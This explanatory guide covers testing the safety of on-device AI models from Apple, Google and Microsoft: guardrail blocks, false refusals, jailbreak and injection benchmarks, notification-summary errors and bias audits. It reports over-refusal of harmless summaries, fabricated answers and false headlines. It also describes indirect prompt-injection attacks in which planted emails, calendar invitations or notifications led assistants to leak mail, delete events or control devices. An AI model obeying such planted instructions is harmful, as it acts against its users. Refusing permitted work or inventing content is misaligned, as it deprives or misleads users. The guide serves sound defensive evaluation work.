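When a prompt arrives, a small part of the network selects a set of experts, and the device loads them into working memory next to the permanent weights. Many large models select new experts for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that, so Apple's model selects a new set only periodically as it writes. Apple fixes the number of active parameters in advance for each feature. The results Apple published in June for Siri's voices and for dictation came from the model running with 1 billion active parameters.

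"AFM 3 Core Advanced" refers to a store of weights from which the device assembles different models. Different experts could be active for two wordings of the same request, or at the beginning and end of a long answer. There seems to be no public test of whether refusals vary with the choice of experts. Until there is one, a tester should use several wordings of each prompt, include some tasks with long answers, and not assume that a rate measured through the developer interface applies to a feature that may use a different number of active parameters.

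### The same weights on a different processor

The same weights can produce different answers on different chips. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 if the computer adds from left to right and rounds at each step, but 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. Chips add in different orders, and some use fewer digits than others. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

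Kaya tested a comparably small disturbance by compressing the three models only as far as 8 bits. Between 7 and 35 percent of the replies matched the original model's word for word, and the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of the prompts. The verdicts changed in both directions, so the overall rate of harmful answers hardly moved. Running the uncompressed models in two different programs did not significantly change that rate either. A tester who moves from one chip to another should probably expect many different answers but a similar failure rate, and should investigate if the rate changes.

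Other differences come from the software that runs the model on the chip. Microsoft offers speculative decoding for Phi Silica only on PCs with an AI chip. A small draft model proposes several tokens at once and the main model checks them, which in its standard form speeds up the answer without changing its quality. During the preview of Gemini Nano 4, phones without a supported AI chip ran the model on their main processor. Chou and Chang (2026) warned in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that this setup did not represent the final performance. They may have meant only speed, but a test record should still include which processor ran the model.

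### Choosing a stand-in

Using an open relative as a stand-in for the system model gives the tester access to the weights and lets them run thousands of prompts overnight. The stand-in's value depends on how closely it matches the system model.

| | Gemma 4 for Gemini Nano 4 | An open Phi model for Phi Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Google calls Gemma 4 the foundation of Nano 4 | Microsoft's transparency note names no open parent |
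| Size | E2B matches Nano 4 Fast, E4B matches Nano 4 Full | Some open Phi models are close in size to Phi Silica |
| Compression | The tester's download may differ from Google's version | The tester's download may differ from Microsoft's version |
| Later training | Unknown | Microsoft tuned Phi Silica for use on PCs; details unknown |
| Adapters | The download lacks Google's task adapters | The download lacks Microsoft's summarizing and rewriting functions |
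| Filter | None in the download, always on in AICore | None in the download, adjustable in Windows |

Gemma 4 is the better stand-in, provided the tester matches the versions. Nano 4 Fast and Nano 4 Full can answer the same prompt differently, and an older Nano can differ from both. When Android Authority asked for the solution to 3x + 27 = 48, both Nano 4 versions correctly gave 7, while Nano 3 gave 8. A test of Gemma 4 therefore reveals little about the many phones that still run older models.

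It is hard even to choose which open Phi model should represent Phi Silica in tests. When Wang and colleagues tested several small Phi models, Phi-3.5-mini gave harmful answers 36 percent of the time and Phi-4-mini 28 percent, averaged over all attacks. Under one attack, the rates were 83 and 33 percent. A tester who used one of them to represent Phi Silica could be badly wrong, and the result would soon be out of date because Microsoft plans to replace Phi Silica in January.

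The bit count on a compressed model's label can also be inaccurate. Ferrara divided the size of the weights by the number of parameters and found that one "2-bit" file averaged 2.8 bits per parameter. Even a stand-in with exactly the same number of bits would not reproduce the rounding errors in the vendor's model, so it is worth testing the stand-in both uncompressed and in one or two compressed versions. If the versions give different results for a prompt, the tester has little basis for predicting what the phone will do with it.

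### Checking the stand-in against the real model

Before drawing any conclusion about the system model, the tester should run the same prompts on both models and publish how well the results agree.

1. Choose the prompts before seeing any results. Include harmless requests as well as requests that the safety policy covers. Prompts selected because they defeated the stand-in would make it look worse than the real model.
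2. Use the same instructions, sampling method and answer length on both. Make some of the prompts difficult, since two models that refuse every obvious request will agree perfectly and reveal nothing.
3. Record filter blocks on the real system separately, because the stand-in has no filter that could produce them.
4. Have people grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Compare the stand-in with its own 8-bit version, which shows how much disagreement a trivial change produces.

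Suppose that 300 policy prompts get an answer from both models, with these results.

| | System model acceptable | System model harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in acceptable | 246 | 9 |
| Stand-in harmful | 27 | 18 |

The models agree on 264 prompts, or 88 percent. That sounds good, but most answers are acceptable, so even unrelated models would often agree. The stand-in fails on 15 percent of prompts and the system model on 9 percent. If the failures were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

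0.85 × 0.91 + 0.15 × 0.09 ≈ 0.79.

Cohen's kappa measures the models' agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. Here it is (0.88 − 0.787) / (1 − 0.787) ≈ 0.44, which is only moderate.

Testing the stand-in alone would make the phone look more dangerous than it is, because the stand-in fails on 27 prompts that the phone's system model handles safely. The stand-in's failure rate is 6 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 10, so it is a poor estimate of the phone's. The test would also miss the 9 prompts on which only the system model fails, which are a third of that model's 27 failures.

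This stand-in would still be useful for finding prompts to try on the phone. But an acceptable answer from the stand-in is weak evidence that the phone's system model would also answer acceptably, and a report should not present it as a result for that model.

The tester should do the same calculation for each type of task and for refusals of the harmless prompts. Models that agree closely when answering questions may still summarize differently, especially if the phone uses an adapter for summaries. Google can update Gemini Nano 4 without releasing a new Gemma, so the tester should repeat the check after each update.

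## Testing harmful prompts with the filter accounted for

An open stand-in shows how a model answers a harmful prompt, but on the real device the safety filter may stop the prompt before the model receives it. The number of harmful answers that reach users measures their exposure, but it doesn't show whether the filter or the model prevented the rest. Testers need to know which one did, because attackers look for prompts that filters miss.

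### How each system reports a block

Apple's guardrails check both the model's input and its output. Apple explained in its 2025 talk on prompt design and safety that the input includes the developer's instructions and any tool calls, as well as the user's prompt. If the guardrails block either the input or the output, the app receives a `guardrailViolation` error instead of an answer.

The model itself can also refuse. With guided output, where the model must fill in a fixed structure, a refusal can come back as a different error from the filter's. In plain text, it may be only an apology, which a test program would log as a successful answer unless it checked for refusals.

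Two threads on Apple's developer forum show why blocks and refusals need separate counts. In *Foundation Models*, a developer describes an app that summarized users' own glucose and menstrual-cycle data. It worked on iOS 26, but on the second beta of iOS 27 the model refused every prompt, even with looser guardrails. In *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, developers report that the model began refusing harmless prompts after version 26.4, in which Apple also adjusted the guardrails to block harmless content less often. If they are right, the model became stricter even though the filter became more lenient, and a tester who counted only guardrail errors would have recorded an improvement.

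Apple also offers a more permissive guardrail setting for apps that transform existing text, such as news summarizers. An Apple employee recommends it in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* but warns that the model may still refuse. The setting works only for plain text. *Safety and Best Practices*, a guide for app developers, confirmed by testing that the default guardrails apply to guided output whichever setting the developer chose.

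This limitation may explain why the permissive setting changed only one of 304 items for Pandey and colleagues. They used guided output unless they noted otherwise, so the setting may never have taken effect. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the setting affects plain text.

Android gives testers more detail. According to Google's *GenAiException.ErrorCode*, an app receives code 4 or 15 when the request fails a policy check, and code 11 when the generated response fails one. However, Capawesome's *Capacitor ML Kit GenAI Prompt Plugin*, an unofficial source, warns developers that output from the Prompt API is "not moderated". Google is the better authority on its own software, but testers can easily check whether output is filtered. If code 11 appears repeatedly on harmful prompts and never on harmless ones, the phone is almost certainly filtering output.

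The Windows filter can assign one text to several of its four categories of harm, each with a default threshold of "medium". Microsoft's page on content moderation is unclear about the thresholds. It describes "medium" as returning content of severity 0 to 3, but according to the same page, Windows blocks severity 3 and above. It lists "high" as unavailable, yet the sample code uses it. Testers should therefore send the same prompts, graded from mild to severe, at every setting and record the results.

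| Outcome | Apple | Android | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks the prompt | Guardrail error | Code 4 or 15 | Change only the prompt threshold and compare |
| Filter blocks the answer | The same guardrail error | Code 11 | Change only the answer threshold and compare |
| Model refuses | Refusal error, or an apology in the text | Refusal in the text | Refusal in the text |

Guardrail errors can occur because safety-model files are missing, as happens with an unsupported language setting. In *Reply to Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, a developer reports the same kind of error on simulated iPhones. Starting each run with a few plainly harmless prompts will expose this problem.

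Streaming, where text appears on screen as the model writes it, needs its own test. Google warns that a block can interrupt a stream and advises apps to remove the incomplete text. The user may already have read it, so testers should save and grade the partial answer. On Windows, according to Microsoft's platform card, Phi Silica's safety checks run more often during streaming, so the same prompt could be blocked in one mode and answered in the other.

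### Combining the filter's rate with the model's

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts. The input filter stops 800. The model answers 10 percent of the other 200 harmfully, which makes 20 harmful answers, and the output filter catches half of them. The user would see 10 harmful outputs, or 1 percent of the prompts:

0.2 (pass the input filter) × 0.1 (get a harmful answer) × 0.5 (pass the output filter) = 0.01.

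The second number has to come from the 200 prompts that got past the input filter, because they are not typical of the full 1,000. Many will be requests that hide their purpose, and wording that gets past the filter may also get a harmful answer from the model. If an unfiltered stand-in answers 10 percent of all 1,000 prompts harmfully, but the model answers 30 percent of the 200 harmfully, using the stand-in's figure would make the result a third of what it should be.

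| | Model fails on 10% of what reaches it | Model fails on 30% of what reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts that pass the input filter | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful answers from the model | 20 | 60 |
| Harmful answers that pass the output filter | 10 | 30 |
| Share of all prompts | 1% | 3% |

Both columns are consistent with a model that, without a filter, would answer 100 of the 1,000 prompts harmfully. The filter lets through 20 of those 100 prompts in the first column and 60 in the second.

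Apple's talk compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where something falls through only if the holes line up. Multiplying the failure rates from separate tests of the filter and the model is accurate only if the two fail independently. They may fail on the same prompts more often than chance would predict if the vendor trained them on similar examples of harm, because both would then be weak on whatever the examples left out. The tester has to run the same prompts through the whole system to find out.

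The output filter's share is harder to measure because a block hides the answer. Suppose the tester sees 10 harmful answers and 14 output blocks across 200 prompts. Some of the blocked answers may have been harmless, such as a polite refusal that mentioned the subject. The model therefore gave between 10 and 24 harmful answers, or 5 to 12 percent, and the filter caught between 0 and 58 percent of them.

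On Windows, the tester can narrow this range by loosening the answer threshold and rerunning the prompts. On Apple devices, the permissive setting may reveal some of the hidden answers if the output is plain text. Android has no such setting, so the best substitute is to test an unfiltered copy of Gemma 4, which may not behave like the built-in model.

An overall block rate can also hide a gap in what the filter covers. Suppose a test has 250 prompts in each of four categories, and the filter blocks 98, 96, 94 and 32 percent of them. It blocks 800 of the 1,000 prompts, or 80 percent, even though it misses most of the fourth category. The weak category is likely to be one the filter wasn't designed for. Fraud, for example, is not among Microsoft's four categories, so a test that used only those four would miss it. Evaluators should therefore report the counts for each category and include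 prompts for harms that the vendor's list omits.

### Measuring false blocks

To measure false blocks, the tester pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same subject, length and vocabulary. For instance, the tester could pair a request to write a threatening letter with a request for help reporting one to the police. If the filter blocks both, it is probably reacting to the subject or the words.

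XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 harmless prompts of this kind and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Researchers who build filters use it to check for false blocks, as in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). But its prompts are short questions, and people mostly give system models longer texts to summarize or rewrite, so a tester would need to add news articles, family messages and medical letters.

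Developers' complaints are a good source of ideas for these texts. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer working on a news reader writes that Apple's guardrails rejected any article about someone dying. Another developer's journal entries were blocked because they discussed a violent crime against a friend. A third developer got a guardrail error when asking for the capital of France in beta 3 of iOS 26, though the model answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The France question worked again in the next beta.

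*False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* reports that an app tested on the iOS 27 beta triggers a guardrail error when given the prompt "Tell me about Judd Trump", which refers to a snooker player. The permissive setting prevents the error for plain text but not for guided output, which the app needs to display player cards. *Safety and Best Practices* describes getting around the same limitation by requesting structured data as plain text. A result for one output format may therefore not hold for another, even within the same app.

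These reports are anecdotes and can't be used to estimate how often the filter blocks requests, because people post about failures and rarely about articles that went through. Two developers in the first thread put their failure rate at 50 percent or more, but neither gave a count. A tester could easily turn the snooker case into a measurement by asking the same question about 50 players, then about athletes in other sports who share a surname with a politician, and comparing the block rates.

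Pandey and colleagues measured false refusal rates, which varied greatly by task. Apple's model refused 18 percent of their harmless summarization requests but only one of 150 ordinary questions (0.7 percent). A tester who used only questions would have concluded that false refusals were very rare.

The same audit found a serious problem that harmful-content filters are not designed to catch. Pandey and colleagues asked the models 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. Apple's model confidently made up answers to 69 percent of them, compared with between 7 and 26 percent for three open models of similar size. A made-up answer about a medicine could hurt someone without containing any word that would trigger a filter.

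Matched prompts are deliberately difficult, so they exaggerate how often ordinary users encounter false blocks. A sample of everyday requests gives a better estimate. Even if a filter blocks only a small share of harmless requests, most of its blocks can be mistakes. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 90 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will block 90 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so 96 percent of its blocks will be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on the feature. Failing to summarize a doctor's warning, for example, could do more harm than failing to summarize a football report.

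### CyCraft's test of Apple's beta model

The most detailed public test of Apple's model against harmful prompts is the one CyCraft ran in June 2025 on the first beta of macOS 26. CyCraft sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about attacks on AI, but most of its findings were favourable to Apple. It took prompts from public research and ran them on Apple's developer version and several other small models. Jailbreak prompts tried to get forbidden content, injection prompts tried to override the developer's instructions, and extraction prompts tried to make the model reveal those instructions.

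| Test | Prompts | Apple | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4.1-nano | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 2,280 | 99.5% | Not stated | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Injection | 196 | 70.4% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 55.1% |
| Extraction | 300 | 75.9% | 58.2% | 51.7% | 44.1% |

Higher scores indicate safer behavior, but only the injection scores are shares of prompts that a model resisted. For jailbreaks, another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 1, and CyCraft reported the average. Apple's model lost 0.5 percent of the available points, which could mean about 11 complete failures or more than 100 slight ones. The extraction score depends on how much of the answer's wording matched the secret instructions, so a model that revealed them in paraphrase would still score well.

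In the jailbreak and injection tests, CyCraft counted every guardrail error as a success for Apple. CyCraft notes that the guardrails stopped most jailbreak prompts before the model produced anything, so Apple's 99.5 percent score mainly measures the filter. Counting errors this way is reasonable for judging the product, but open models normally run without a filter. CyCraft didn't report how many harmless prompts the guardrails blocked. Developers complained about false blocks in the betas that summer, so part of the high score may have come from a filter that blocked too much.

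Apple's lead over Qwen3 in the injection test is negligible. It is about two prompts out of 196, or 1 percentage point, and the margin of error on the difference is roughly 9 points either way. Apple's lead over Llama is about 30 prompts, which is too large to attribute to chance.

CyCraft also tested Apple's advice to put important instructions in capital letters. It had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the safety rules with key terms in capitals, and the share of injection attempts that Apple's model resisted rose from 70.4 to 76.0 percent. CyCraft called this gain of 11 prompts, from 138 to 149, significant. Because both runs used the same prompts, the gain should be checked with the paired test used earlier for updates. That test needs the number of prompts that changed in each direction, but CyCraft gave only the totals. The p-value would be about 0.001 if 11 prompts improved and none got worse,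 but about 0.16, which is weak evidence, if 31 improved and 20 got worse. The rewriting may also have made the rules clearer in other ways, so the capital letters may not have caused the gain.

In the last part of the study, an attacking AI model started from 50 known harmful requests and kept rewording them in response to the answers from Apple's model. CyCraft's reviewers judged that 13 of the 50 runs ended with technical detail that could help an attacker, and that another five were borderline. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be from 16 to 40 percent. This result is far worse than the jailbreak score suggests, and it shows that a fixed list of old prompts is a poor test of the risk from an attacker who adapts.

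It is unclear, though, whether the 13 runs were failures, because the rewording had moved many requests towards academic or technical questions, and some of the answers resembled ordinary training material for security staff. CyCraft acknowledged this and declined to give a success rate. A stronger test would have had people grade the answers without knowing the original requests, and would have compared the answers with web search results. The two examples CyCraft describes concern computer intrusion and counterfeit goods, but it names self-harm, violence and adult sexual material as the targets of Apple's guardrails, so the filter may not have been designed to block them.

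CyCraft tested a beta of a model that Apple has since replaced. RSAC's later *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that an attack got past both the filters and the model's own safeguards in 76 of 100 tries. RSAC, which runs a large security conference, told Apple about the attack in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its defences in version 26.4. RSAC had seen no sign of criminals using the attack, and it gives no success rate against version 26.4. There seems to be no comparable public test of Gemini Nano, Phi Silica or the models in iOS 27.

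### When the attack comes from someone else

CyCraft's injection test used direct prompt injection, where the hostile text comes from the user. The likely victim is the app's developer, whose rules the user gets around, whereas the victim of indirect prompt injection is the user.

Apple's model gives the developer's instructions priority over the prompt, and Apple tells developers never to put untrusted text in the instructions. That helps against both direct and indirect injection, but an email is still in the same prompt as the user's request. A high score on direct injection therefore doesn't show that a mail summarizer is safe.

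Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested three Gemini-powered assistants that can act for the user: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. They planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents sent to their own accounts. The attacks began when the user asked an ordinary question about mail or meetings. In 14 scenarios, the assistants took actions such as deleting calendar events, leaking emails, operating home appliances and starting a video stream.

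Nassi and colleagues rated 73 percent of the threats they analyzed as high to critical risk. This figure doesn't measure how often attacks worked. They scored each threat for impact and likelihood. Impact is the worst of the threat's financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. For example, an attack that takes less than a day to prepare and works at any time, with an ordinary laptop and no expertise, scores 3 on four factors. If it also requires the victim's email address and a routine question from the victim, it scores 2 on the other two, for an average of 2.67, or "very likely". If the attack exposes the victim's calendar, the impact is "severe" and the overall risk is "very high".

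Google responded by adding confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Nassi and colleagues judged that such defences could lower the risk to between very low and medium. Google said it had tested its defences extensively, but it gave no success rates in its summary statement. The assistants ran on Google's large server models, so the study doesn't show how Gemini Nano would respond to the same emails.

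Studies of agents that operate phones report attack success rates. *Not an A11y* (2026) attacked MobileRun, software that lets a language model control an Android phone. With the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, instructions hidden in a notification succeeded in 80 percent of tests, and several kinds of planted app content succeeded in 85 to 95 percent. The model Qwen3.6 resisted several of the attacks better. These results show that phone notifications can carry an attack, but they are not estimates for Gemini Intelligence, which has different safeguards and a much smaller on-device model.

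*MIRAGE* (2026) tested five phone-operating agents on 1,111 samples with planted user content, such as posts and product listings, and found all five vulnerable. Attack success depended less on the model than on the app and the attacker's goal. Attacks worked more often in apps full of user-written posts and listings, such as Amazon and Facebook, than in messaging apps such as WhatsApp. An evaluator with limited time would therefore learn more by testing one assistant in many apps than many assistants in one app.

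### Designing an indirect injection test

The planted instruction can be harmless. To test a mail summarizer, for example, the tester can invent 200 emails and add to each a sentence asking for an irrelevant word in the summary. A copy of each email without that sentence serves as a control, in case the word turns up anyway. If the model obeys, it has followed a stranger's instruction, and the tester hasn't had to write anything dangerous. This also makes the test easier to reconcile with a vendor's terms, though the limits on automated use still apply. A model that obeys a trivial request might still refuse a harmful one, so the test measures whether the model follows planted instructions, not how much damage an attacker could do.

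The tester also has to know whether the model received the planted instruction. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) separates runs in which the model read the instruction and ignored it from runs that ended before the model reached it. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time when the instruction appeared at the first step of a task and never when it appeared at the fifth. Without this distinction, a tester could mistake the drop to zero for growing resistance even if the agent had finished before reaching the instruction. Claude Haiku followed none of the instructions, partly because it resisted them and partly because it used its tools less.

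The same problem affects summaries. Because of its short input limit, Phi Silica may never receive an instruction planted at the end of a long email. Suppose that 50 of the 200 emails lose the instruction this way and the model obeys it in 15 of the rest. The failure rate is 7.5 percent of all emails but 10 percent of those in which the model received the instruction. The second figure better estimates how often the model would obey if an attacker moved the instruction to the beginning. Placing the instruction at the start, middle and end of different emails tests this directly.

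To test a feature that can take actions, the tester needs dummy accounts and a log of every action the assistant proposes, starts and completes. *Not an A11y* found that agents sometimes took unauthorized actions even when the attack as a whole failed. For example, an assistant might open a banking app on a stranger's instructions and then stop at a confirmation screen. A tester who recorded only completed payments would credit the model with preventing the loss, although the confirmation screen had prevented it.

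## Testing features that act without being asked

A notification summary can cause harm without any attack. When a friend sends an ordinary message, the phone automatically condenses it and shows the recipient the short version under the friend's name. If the summary is wrong, the recipient believes something false and will probably think the friend wrote it.

Tests built around harmful prompts are poorly suited to automatic summaries, because the user writes no prompt, the source text is harmless, and a safety filter would seldom recognize a false summary. "Surgery cancelled" can be accurate for one message and dangerously wrong for another, so testers have to grade each summary against its source. They also have to compare summaries with each other, because a set of accurate summaries can still be slanted, for example by mentioning some people's ethnicity but not others'.

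### The false BBC headline

Apple launched its notification summaries in the UK in December 2024. In the week of the launch, one summary combined three BBC News alerts and began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who is accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment.

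A summary of New York Times alerts had contained a similar error in November, though the BBC could not verify a screenshot of it. In January 2025, BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* described two more errors that appeared within hours of each other.

| Subject of the news story | Text of the summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | An event that never happened |
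| A warrant for the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu | "Netanyahu arrested" | A step towards an arrest became an arrest |
| Luke Littler's win in a darts semi-final | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | A win in one round became the title |
| A gay Brazilian tennis player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | One person replaced another |

The last column could be the start of a grading sheet. The Littler error also shows why graders should check a summary against its source rather than the facts. Littler did win the final that evening, so a grader who looked up the result the next day could have marked the summary correct.

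Because the feature combines alerts, a tester has to decide whether to measure errors per item or per notification. If each item has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, a notification with three items has about a 3 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³). BBC News points out that most people's summaries are probably unique, since each phone combines whichever alerts have arrived. To reproduce an error, a tester needs the same alerts in the same group. Running the headline alone is also useful, because an error that appears only in the group may mean the model is mixing up the stories.

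Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, called on Apple to withdraw the feature. Apple first responded by promising clearer labels. Engadget's *Apple will more clearly label Apple Intelligence notification summaries soon* printed in full a statement in which Apple described the summaries as optional, for people who "choose to opt in", and noted that users could tap to see the original text. But MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* had reported that the feature was on by default. The option to view the original text also helps only readers who already suspect a mistake.

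On January 16, Apple went further and suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in the test version of iOS 18.3. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported that Apple had also put the remaining summaries in italics and added a warning about errors. Summaries of emails and personal messages continued.

Publishers were well placed to force this change because many people receive the same news alert and the publisher knows exactly what it wrote. Only one person may see a wrong summary of a private message, and that person may never open the original. People can report a bad summary to Apple, but when the BBC covered the errors, Apple had not said how many reports it had received.

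Apple restored news summaries in September 2025 with iOS 26. The system now asks people to switch summaries on or off for three groups of apps, and the news group comes with a red warning that summarizing "may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to Cunningham, quoted in *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. Each news summary also has a footer naming Apple Intelligence as its source. The footer should reduce the damage to publishers, but it doesn't show readers which summaries are wrong. A tester could measure the footer's effect by showing people summaries with and without it and asking who wrote them.

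The evidence on whether accuracy improved is anecdotal. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports about one wrong summary a week in the past and none that the reviewer could recall on iOS 26. TechRadar's Swedish-language *Jag har stängt av den här Apple Intelligence-funktionen i iOS 26* reports that some summaries were still wrong and that more of them left out important details.

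Personal impressions are a weak guide because the error rate may be low. Someone who gets 50 summaries a day and notices one mistake a week is noticing mistakes in about 0.3 percent of them. A run of 1,000 summaries without a mistake would be good evidence that the rate had fallen below 0.3 percent, and the phone would produce that many in three weeks. But someone would have to compare every summary with its source, which people use the feature to avoid reading.

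### What AI Forensics found

*On-Device Foundational Biases* (February 12, 2026), by the nonprofit AI Forensics, seems to be the most extensive public test of bias in Apple's summaries. For its four tests, AI Forensics built an app that sent texts to Apple's on-device model through the developer interface and collected the summaries.

The first test concerned ethnicity. AI Forensics wrote 200 fictional news stories, each in four versions with a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian protagonist. Apple Intelligence summarized every version ten times, for a total of 8,000 summaries. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, it kept the protagonist's ethnicity in 53 percent of summaries when the protagonist was white, 64 percent when Black, 86 percent when Hispanic and 89 percent when Asian.

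In summaries of versions of the same story, the model mentioned a person's ethnicity more often when the person was Asian than when they were white. A summary can reasonably include or omit ethnicity, but doing so unequally is a problem. Because every version stated the person's ethnicity, the test can't show that the model assumes most people are white, which is how AppleInsider interpreted the result.

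The second test used 200 real BBC headlines. The summaries kept women's first names 80 percent of the time and men's 69 percent of the time, and more often referred to men by surname alone. This test provides weaker evidence than the ethnicity test because the men and women in the headlines were different people, and a famous politician may appear by surname regardless of sex. The sample is also small: if half the headlines were about women and each headline counts once, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 11-point gap runs from about −1 to 23 points. Swapping men's and women's names in the same headlines would be a better test.

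For the third test, AI Forensics generated more than 70,000 short scenarios, each with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. An example might be "The surgeon called the nurse before she went home." A faithful summary would leave open who went home. The model attached the pronoun to one of the two people in 77 percent of cases, and 67 percent of those choices followed gender stereotypes. Multiplying the two gives the share of all scenarios that ended in a stereotype:

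0.77 × 0.67 ≈ 0.52.

In another 25 percent of scenarios, the model made a choice that went against the stereotype, and in 23 percent it made no choice. If it had made the same number of choices by coin toss, it would have followed the stereotype in about 38 percent of scenarios, so stereotyping accounts for only about 13 percentage points of the 52 percent in which it did. The larger fault is that the model chose at all, since even a choice against the stereotype added information that wasn't in the text.

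The fourth test had 900 scenarios covering eight other social characteristics, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. In one scenario, a text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and said that one of the two had tested positive, without saying which. The summary attributed the positive result to the gay client. In another, the text said that one of two panelists didn't know the topic, and the summary identified that person as the panelist of short stature. AI Forensics repeated this test on Gemma3-1B, an open-weight Google model about a third the size of Apple's.

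| | Apple's model | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios where the model invented a link | 15% (135) | 6% (54) |
| Share of invented links that were stereotyped | 72% | 59% |
| Stereotyped links as a share of all scenarios | 10.8% (97) | 3.5% (32) |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages. Apple's model produced a stereotyped link about three times as often as the other model, mostly because it invented links more often. The gap between the rates of invention, 15 and 6 percent, has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 12 points, if the scenarios are independent. It is much less certain that Apple's model was more prone to stereotypes when it did invent a link. The percentages for that comparison, 72 and 59, are based on only 135 and 54 invented links, and the interval for the gap is about −2 to 28 points.

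Gemma's result suggests that a small model doesn't have to invent links as often as Apple's did, but it doesn't show that Gemma writes better summaries. A model that mostly copies its source will invent very little, so a fair comparison would also grade how short and useful the summaries were.

Press reports generally said the study analyzed more than 10,000 summaries, a figure that almost certainly excludes the job scenarios. Including them would bring the total to at least 79,000. The other three tests come to 9,100 summaries if the model summarized each headline once, or 10,900 if it summarized each one ten times, as it did the stories. The second total would fit the press figure, but that explanation is a guess. It is safer to quote each result with the size of its own test. Some reports also called the texts notification summaries, although they came from AI Forensics' app, not Apple's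 notification feature.

### Ten summaries of one story

The ethnicity test produced 2,000 summaries for each group from only 200 stories, with ten summaries per story. If the model keeps the word "white" in one summary of a story, it is more likely to keep it in the other nine, perhaps because the word matters to the plot or appears in the first sentence. Ten summaries of the same story therefore provide less information than ten summaries of different stories.

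Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. With n summaries in total, m summaries of each story, and a correlation ρ between summaries of the same story, it is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

ρ ranges from 0, where summaries of the same story are no more alike than summaries of different stories, to 1, where summaries of the same story always agree and the last nine add no information. The table shows how this applies to the 53 percent figure for white protagonists.

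| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | ± 2.2 points |
| 0.5 | 364 | ± 5.1 points |
| 1 | 200 | ± 6.9 points |

The main result holds even in the worst case. With 200 cases in each group, the 36-point gap between Asian and white protagonists has an interval of about 28 to 44 points. The 11-point gap between Black and white protagonists is less certain, with an interval of about 1 to 21 points. These intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the four groups as unrelated when they share the same 200 stories. A better method would calculate how much more often the model kept one ethnicity than another in each story, then average the 200 differences.

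*Bias in News Summarization* (2023), which tested older models, acknowledges a similar limit in one of its checks for gender bias, which used so few texts that the confidence intervals were fairly wide. For the same reason, the 70,000 job scenarios may provide less evidence than their number suggests. If AI Forensics made them by putting many pairs of jobs into a few sentence patterns, the result could depend heavily on those patterns, and adding more jobs wouldn't reveal that dependence.

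Summarizing the same story several times shows how consistently the model treats it. A rate of 53 percent could mean that the model always keeps the ethnicity in about half the stories and never in the rest, or that this happens about half the time for every story. In the first case, a tester can look for what the affected stories have in common. In the second, two people who receive the same message could easily see different summaries. But 2,000 stories summarized once each give a better estimate of the overall rate than 200 summarized ten times.

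### From the developer interface to the lock screen

AppleInsider considers the artificial texts the biggest flaw in the study. AI Forensics itself describes them as "synthetic constructions" built to test for particular biases, and acknowledges that real messages may be worded differently and may not contain such ambiguous pronouns.

There is evidence that contrived tests can mislead. *Bias in Language Models* (2025) compared standard bias tests, which look at the next word a model predicts, with more realistic tasks such as writing bedtime stories and English exercises. The model that did best on the standard tests was no more likely than one picked at random to be the least biased on the realistic tasks. AI Forensics' tests are closer to real use because the model had to write a summary. But the job and social scenarios show only what the model does with an ambiguous text, not how often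 people receive one. This criticism applies less to the ethnicity test, which used real headlines and invented texts that were not ambiguous.

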